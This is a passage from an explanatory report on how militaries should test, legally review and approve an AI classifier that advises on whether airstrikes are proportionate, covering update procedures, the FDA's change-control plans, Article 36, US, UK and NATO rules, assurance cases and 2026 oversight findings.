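6. **Keep the old version ready.** Decide in advance which problems will trigger a return to it, and practise the switch. After a return, staff must recheck any attack that the withdrawn version cleared and nobody has yet launched.

The list of changed verdicts saves advisers time. Suppose both versions process the same 10,000 files and differ on 200. There are only two possible verdicts, so exactly one version is right about each of the 200, and advisers can measure the difference in accuracy by labelling only those files. At about ten minutes per file, this takes about 33 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 for all 10,000.

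| Change | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged before, cleared now | 50 | 30 |
| Cleared before, flagged now | 100 | 20 |

The new version corrects 150 of the old version's verdicts and gets 50 wrong that were right before, so its error rate is one percentage point lower. It also makes 70 fewer false clearances overall, but it clears 30 disproportionate attacks that the old version would have rejected. If most of those 30 involve bridges, for example, the developer should repair that fault before release, even though the overall error rate fell. The list does not show mistakes that both versions make, so the sealed test is still necessary.

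An urgent update can follow a shorter procedure if it only replaces clearances with "no verdict". For instance, a headquarters might discover that the classifier misjudges attacks on apartment blocks and exclude them the same day. Such an update cannot create a new false clearance, but testers still need to check that the exclusion works and that staff don't treat "no verdict" as permission.

### Change plans for medical AI

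The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates similar updates to medical devices. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, describes how a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan lists the specific changes, sets out how the manufacturer will test each one and what result counts as a pass, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application for each, as Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

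The guidance recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, which helps guard against bio-creep. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the problem, it must record the failure and leave the change out. The FDA will also consider plans for automatic updates, but notes that they add complexity and suggests setting clear limits on them.

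One of its invented examples is a hospital monitor that warns when a patient is becoming unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the detection rate stays within an agreed margin of the original. In one scenario, the retrained model meets both conditions, and the manufacturer can release it. In another, the model also predicts instability before it begins, but the plan doesn't cover advertising the device for that purpose.

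A plan for a proportionality classifier could similarly cover evolving the same kind of rules on newly labelled cases to reduce false alarms. Counting psychological harm or adding power stations to the permitted targets would fall outside the plan and require a new validation. The authority would also have to decide whether to accept any drop in the detection rate, since each percentage point would allow the classifier to wrongly clear one more of every 100 disproportionate attacks.

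Medical plans have two advantages that a military would find hard to reproduce. Hospital staff can often find out whether a patient became unstable, whereas every new set of proportionality cases needs a panel of advisers. The FDA is also independent of the manufacturers. If the office that wants an update also approves the plan for it, nobody independent has checked whether the tests are strict enough. The plan also does not remove any official duty to test the new version.

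## Legal review, official test requirements and the decision to deploy

No treaty or national regulation deals specifically with proportionality classifiers. A state that wants to use one has to work out which of its general rules on weapons, testing and military AI apply. Some of these rules are binding, others are guidance, and several may not cover software that only gives advice.

### The duty to review new weapons

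Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state chooses who carries out the review and what evidence they need, and it doesn't have to publish the result.

Whether this duty covers advisory software is disputed. On a narrow reading, a means of warfare is something that forces use to do harm and a method is a way of using it, so a proportionality classifier is neither. It harms nobody until a commander orders an attack, and nobody reviews maps or legal handbooks as weapons, though they also inform that order. On a broad reading, Article 36 covers any program whose output helps determine who gets attacked. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, a paper for the University of Pennsylvania's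 Perry World House, count decision-support systems among AI-enabled weapon systems and apply Article 36 to them. They also say the duty arguably binds states outside the Protocol, as customary law.

A proportionality classifier is a stronger candidate for Article 36 review than most headquarters software, because its output concerns one of the conditions an attack must meet to be lawful. A state that reads Article 36 narrowly and concludes that no review is required still needs much the same test results. Its commanders must verify targets and assess civilian harm, and Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that they can't do so unless they can foresee how their tools will perform.

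The United States has not joined the Protocol, but its own policy and military regulations require legal reviews of new systems, as *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI* (Callahan, 2025) explains. Callahan, who works for the AI company Scale AI, proposes using test results to conduct the review. For proportionality, he would score a system partly on whether it suggests less harmful options, such as a smaller munition or a different angle of attack. A classifier that returns only a label suggests no options, so its legal review should record which other step in the targeting process covers the duty to take precautions.

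Passing a legal review may also prove little. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that reportedly helped generate targets in Gaza, could in principle have met the formal criteria of Article 36. In their view, the problem was the speed and volume at which staff used them. A reviewer can nearly always imagine a lawful use of a proportionality classifier, for example one in which a legal adviser reads its verdict and then redoes the whole assessment. So it makes more sense to review the use that the headquarters intends, including the expected number of files per day and minutes per file.

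A change in how a classifier is used makes its legal review out of date, even if the program stays the same. Assaad and Dorsey call such a change "intention creep" and give the example of Project Maven, which began as a video-analysis tool before operators found they could use it for targeting. A headquarters might acquire a classifier to check finished strike plans and then run it over 500 possible targets to see which are worth planning for. The classifier would then influence which attacks planners propose, an effect the original reviewers never considered.

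### What the American guidebook asks for

The Department of Defense guidebook of February 2025 advises government teams that run developmental tests, which take place while engineers are still working on a system. It is not a regulation, and it may not be meant for Maathuis's classifier, because it does not focus on systems whose only AI is "procedural", meaning that people wrote the rules. It treats these as ordinary software, for which standard software tests are enough.

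The guidebook marks the boundary by citing a 2024 White House budget office memorandum, which excludes systems that follow only human-defined rules and those that "learn solely by repeating an observed practice exactly as it was conducted". The quoted description nearly fits a 54-bit policy evolved to copy a rule table, but it does not fit an evolved rule tree that generalises from advisers' labels, so the guidebook's advice on machine learning applies to the tree. A supplier that sells a product as evolved AI should not be able to have it tested as a lookup table unless it is one.

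For machine learning, the guidebook covers testing the data, then the model trained on them, and then the system that contains the model. For a proportionality classifier, the data are the labelled cases, the model is the set of evolved rules, and the system is the complete arrangement of databases, screens and advisers. Testing should start during research and prototyping and continue after the system enters service. Starting early is especially useful with a genetic algorithm, because the fitness function determines what the search will find. If testers discover after the last generation that the fitness function was badly chosen, developers have to evolve the classifier again.

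The guidebook also asks testers to help write testable requirements. For example, testers can use the order check to test the requirement "More expected harm shall never change a disproportionate verdict to a proportionate one." They cannot test "The classifier shall comply with international humanitarian law", because it specifies neither the cases nor who judges them.

A requirement can be testable in principle and still be useless if nobody can carry out the test. Under the guidebook, a requirement therefore also needs a viable test programme. For instance, a contract might set a maximum overall error rate of just under 0.01%. To show that a classifier meets this, each adviser would have to spend more than two years supplying reference answers. Testers should object before anyone signs the contract, because afterwards the military will either waive the requirement or accept weaker evidence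 for it.

The guidebook presents formal methods as a mathematically rigorous complement to physical tests, but Human Rights Watch argues that they are hard to apply to AI, particularly to probabilistic systems. This objection largely does not apply to small rule trees, so a military that wants formal proofs should specify a small model in the contract.

### Binding American rules

Under US federal law, a major acquisition programme cannot go into full production until it has completed operational tests, in which ordinary users try out the system in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve the test plan, and the contractor's employees generally may not help conduct the test. A Defense Department manual from December 2024 covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

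A small classifier would cost far too little to count as a major programme, but it could come under the Director's oversight as part of a larger one. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Maven became a formal programme in March 2026. If a supplier added a proportionality classifier to Maven, testers would have to test the classifier separately rather than rely on Maven's overall result.

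The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. It binds the whole department, including the military services and the combatant commands. According to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*, its most distinctive requirement is that senior officials review any non-exempt autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon at both stages, along with the under secretary responsible for research before development and the under secretary responsible for acquisition before fielding. If a weapon's operating state changes, for example because of machine learning, it must be tested again.

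A classifier that only advises is not a weapon system, so the directive doesn't cover it unless someone builds it into one. CSIS argues that the definition should include software that directs weapons, because that software increasingly makes the lethal decision. Even the proposed definition might leave out a proportionality classifier, because it still requires that the software can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

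The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it annually after that. The latest public text still appears to be the one from January 2023, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* also lists as the most recent. The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing national-security AI within 120 days (by 3 October). Officials have to review these methods before any publication, and some may stay classified.

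The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that kept evolving a classifier on its own servers and sending out updates would presumably break this rule as soon as an update changed an important verdict.

A department instruction on software, in force since 8 September 2026, may also apply. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, it treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. The instruction's drafters probably had coding assistants in mind, but these records would also help an investigator work out which labels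 and fitness function produced a wrong verdict.

Other recent rules are meant mainly to speed up reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memorandum by Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, on systems that defend against drones. Under the memorandum, lawyers should complete weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The memorandum does not apply to proportionality classifiers. Using the same condition for them would be risky if reviewers looked only for changes to the system, because a classifier's error rate can rise when fighting moves into a city, even if nobody has changed the program or its stated use.

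### The United Kingdom and NATO

British policy is set out in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive that binds the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces and applies to suppliers through their contracts. It concerns defence AI in general, not only weapons, so it would cover a classifier that only advises. It requires each defence organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the standard in the November 2024 version is "appropriate human oversight". The United Kingdom must also comply with Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, to which it is a party.

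NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 keeps six principles of responsible use but has no test rules. Callahan lists the principles as lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The strategy also aims for a verifiable testing framework, but the principles set no maximum error rate, and each ally remains responsible for approving its own systems. This could cause trouble in a multinational headquarters, because if one ally counts psychological harm and another does not, their lawyers can't both approve the same rule table without conditions.

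| Rule | Is it binding? | Does it cover an advisory classifier? | Who approves? | What triggers a new review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Yes, for parties to the Protocol | Disputed | Whoever the state appoints | A new weapon, means or method; for Assaad and Dorsey, also a new use |
| US operational test law | Yes | Only within a major programme or one under the Director's oversight | The Director approves the test plan | Major changes can lead to follow-on tests |
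| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes, within the department | Only as part of a weapon system | Three senior officials, for non-exempt autonomous weapons | A changed operating state, including through machine learning |
| US guidebook | No | Yes, if the classifier does more than copy written rules | Nobody | Nothing specific, since testing continues in service |
| UK JSP 936 | Yes, within the ministry and armed forces | Yes | Officials in the defence organisation concerned | A material change in the system or its use should reopen the assessment |
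| NATO principles | No, they are political commitments | Yes | Each ally | Not specified |

### An assurance case for the classifier

A military could comply with all the binding rules in the table and still have no document that explains why it trusts the classifier. An assurance case provides that explanation as a structured argument, which starts with a claim about the system, breaks that claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. British defence has long required a version of this, the safety case, for aircraft and other dangerous equipment.

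For a proportionality classifier, the top claim might be: "Version 4 is fit to advise a headquarters legal adviser on airstrikes against buildings planned at least a day ahead." It depends on seven claims, which together also show what a state should have on file before use:

| Claim | Evidence on file | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lawyers have reviewed the intended use and settled the disputed points of law | Legal review, with written positions on psychological harm and doubtful cases | Government lawyers |
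| 2. The rules reflect competent judgement | Advisers' verdicts, their rate of agreement, and a record for each rule | Advisers who had no part in development |
| 3. The program follows the rules | State-by-state comparison, or proof of the order relation | A programmer who did not train the classifier |
| 4. False clearances are rare | Results of a sealed test | Operational testers |
| 5. The program abstains when a file is defective | Results for pairs of defective and sound files | Operational testers |
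| 6. Advisers decide better with the program than without it | Results of a trial with users | A team from outside the supplier and the headquarters |
| 7. Nobody can change the program without new tests | Version records and a rehearsed return to the old version | The programme office, with an outside auditor |

Claim 4 could look like this when written out in full, with invented results:

**Claim 4.** On complete files within the intended use, version 4 wrongly clears fewer than 1% of the disproportionate attacks on which advisers agree.

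- **4.1 The reference verdicts are sound.** Three advisers judged each attack separately from the file as it stood before the strike. They saw neither the outcome nor the program's verdict. The test includes only attacks that all three called disproportionate.
- **4.2 There are enough cases.** The program made no false clearances on 420 disproportionate attacks, five from each of 84 operations. With an assumed correlation of 0.1 between errors in the same operation, these are worth 300 independent cases. The claim needs 299.
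- **4.3 The cases resemble real use.** They come from two years of strike plans, including rejected ones, at the headquarters that will use the program.
- **4.4 The developer had no access to the cases.** The test agency stored them, and its access log shows no visits by the supplier.
- **4.5 The tested program is the installed one.** A digital fingerprint of the program, its settings and the numerical range for each input level is the same on both machines.

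Writing out the branch shows limits that a single figure would hide. The method in 4.1 restricts the claim to attacks "on which advisers agree", so the test provides no evidence about contested attacks. The number in 4.2 depends on an assumed correlation. If the correlation were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the 420 cases would be equivalent to only 233 independent ones, and the upper bound on the rate of false clearances would rise to about 1.3%. The claim would then fail even though the program had made no mistakes.

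The structure also lets the responsible officer see which evidence to replace after a change, so the whole programme does not have to be repeated. If the headquarters deploys to another country, the 420 results stay the same, but 4.3 no longer holds, and neither does the top claim. If the supplier adjusts the number of deaths that counts as "medium", 4.5 fails.

An assurance case is reliable only if the people who write and check it are sceptical. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. They had mostly assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. He also criticised the company hired as independent adviser for failing to check the work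 properly.

A proportionality classifier could easily get the same treatment, since a perfect match with its rule table looks like proof that it works. One precaution is to pay a reviewer to challenge the case for the classifier, for example by looking for a disproportionate attack that the program clears or a test file that the developer had seen. Callahan similarly recommends "red teams" that try to fool decision-support systems into breaking the law of armed conflict.

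### Independent testers and the person who signs

Testers' independence depends on who can punish them for reporting bad results. A test team inside the supplier is the least independent. A government team that reports to the programme manager is more independent, but the manager usually has a schedule to keep. Operational testers should report to someone whose career doesn't depend on the classifier entering service. They should also hold the sealed test cases and have the right to send their findings directly to the person who decides whether to deploy the classifier.

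The people who supply the reference verdicts on proportionality must also be independent, so the advisers who wrote the rule table should not judge the test cases. The headquarters that will use the program should supply the participants for the user trial, since its staff know the work, but outsiders should grade the participants' answers.

Someone then has to accept or refuse the classifier for its stated use, a decision known in American practice as accreditation. This person should be senior enough to refuse a popular system and should not work for the office that bought it. Approval should be narrow. For example, it might cover only version 4, for twelve months, and only for planned strikes on buildings other than power stations, water plants and hospitals. It could also prohibit staff from using the classifier to rank targets, and require its suspension after any confirmed false clearance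 until testers have found the cause.

Under the counter-drone memorandum, officials issue interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and commanders also weigh the risk of delay. Delaying a classifier could also do harm, because a good one might stop unlawful attacks that tired staff would approve. But a headquarters can get some of this benefit without relying on an unproven classifier by showing advisers its warnings but not its clearances, and having them review every file as before. Testers would still need to check that advisers don't treat the absence of a warning as a clearance.

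### Practice in 2026

Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it, and that the battlefield has in practice become a testing ground. It considers withdrawing a system that entered service too early an inadequate safeguard, because the attacks have already happened. It also rejects lack of time as an excuse when a military's own choice to use AI created the time pressure. By this reasoning, a headquarters that buys a classifier to approve more strikes per hour could not use its lawyers' workload to excuse a failure to check the verdicts.

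The organisation wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, until states have put safeguards in place. The moratorium would stop a military from basing targeting decisions on a proportionality classifier, however well the classifier did in tests. It might also rule out using the classifier to give a second opinion to a lawyer who has already decided, depending on what counts as a "basis".

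Assaad and Dorsey blame the way militaries develop these systems. Conventional weapons go through systems engineering, a disciplined process that runs from requirements to retirement, but developers of decision-support systems often skip or shorten it to deliver faster. Some developers reply that traditional testing no longer suits complex AI. Assaad and Dorsey agree that the methods need changes but not that they are useless. The developers' argument does not apply to a 54-state classifier, because a tester can check every input.

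Neither publication measures how common inadequate testing is, and militaries release few test results. The best recent figures come from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. It surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects for a report published on 14 October 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Those principles come from a 2021 memorandum, which, according to the GAO's Alissa Czyz, is not a binding department instruction.

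Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department. Even if the GAO had picked them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share from about 12% to 74%. Some of the projects were also at an early stage. Six officials reported that their teams had identified risks in operational use, which may be a good sign, because a team that has looked for risks should find some.

The GAO also found staff shortages. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The division's posts are for policy and education rather than testing. But testers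 are scarcer too, because in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut to 46 people, about half its previous size, saying some of its functions were redundant.

The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to define the council's duties and address the staff shortage, although officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. Responding to the wider criticism, a department official told the news site NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The official added that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

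That is right about responsibility, but it doesn't address the complaint about testing. A commander can be fully responsible for a decision without knowing how often the classifier is wrong. As the example of the busy legal adviser showed, adding an accurate classifier to a human check can even lead to more unlawful attacks.

The human role may also shrink. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* is a Bloomberg report on targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 but did not publish. The revised doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. It states that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and that clear ethical guidelines are needed, but it contains none. If a classifier's verdict let an attack go ahead unless someone objected, the classifier would no longer be decision support,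 and its legal review and user trials would have to start again.

Congress may also set limits. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in mid-2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's approval does not make them law.

### The UN talks

States discussed military AI in two UN settings in 2026. Informal exchanges in Geneva in June covered the subject broadly, including decision-support software. In its briefing for these exchanges, Human Rights Watch asked states to start developing common good practice on testing and legal reviews.

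In November, the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, gave government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Around 100 nations backed the move, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty, which 163 states had called for in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

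Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might not affect proportionality classifiers. The treaty talks concern weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A program that advises a commander doesn't fit that description, so for now its tests depend on existing humanitarian law and each state's own requirements.
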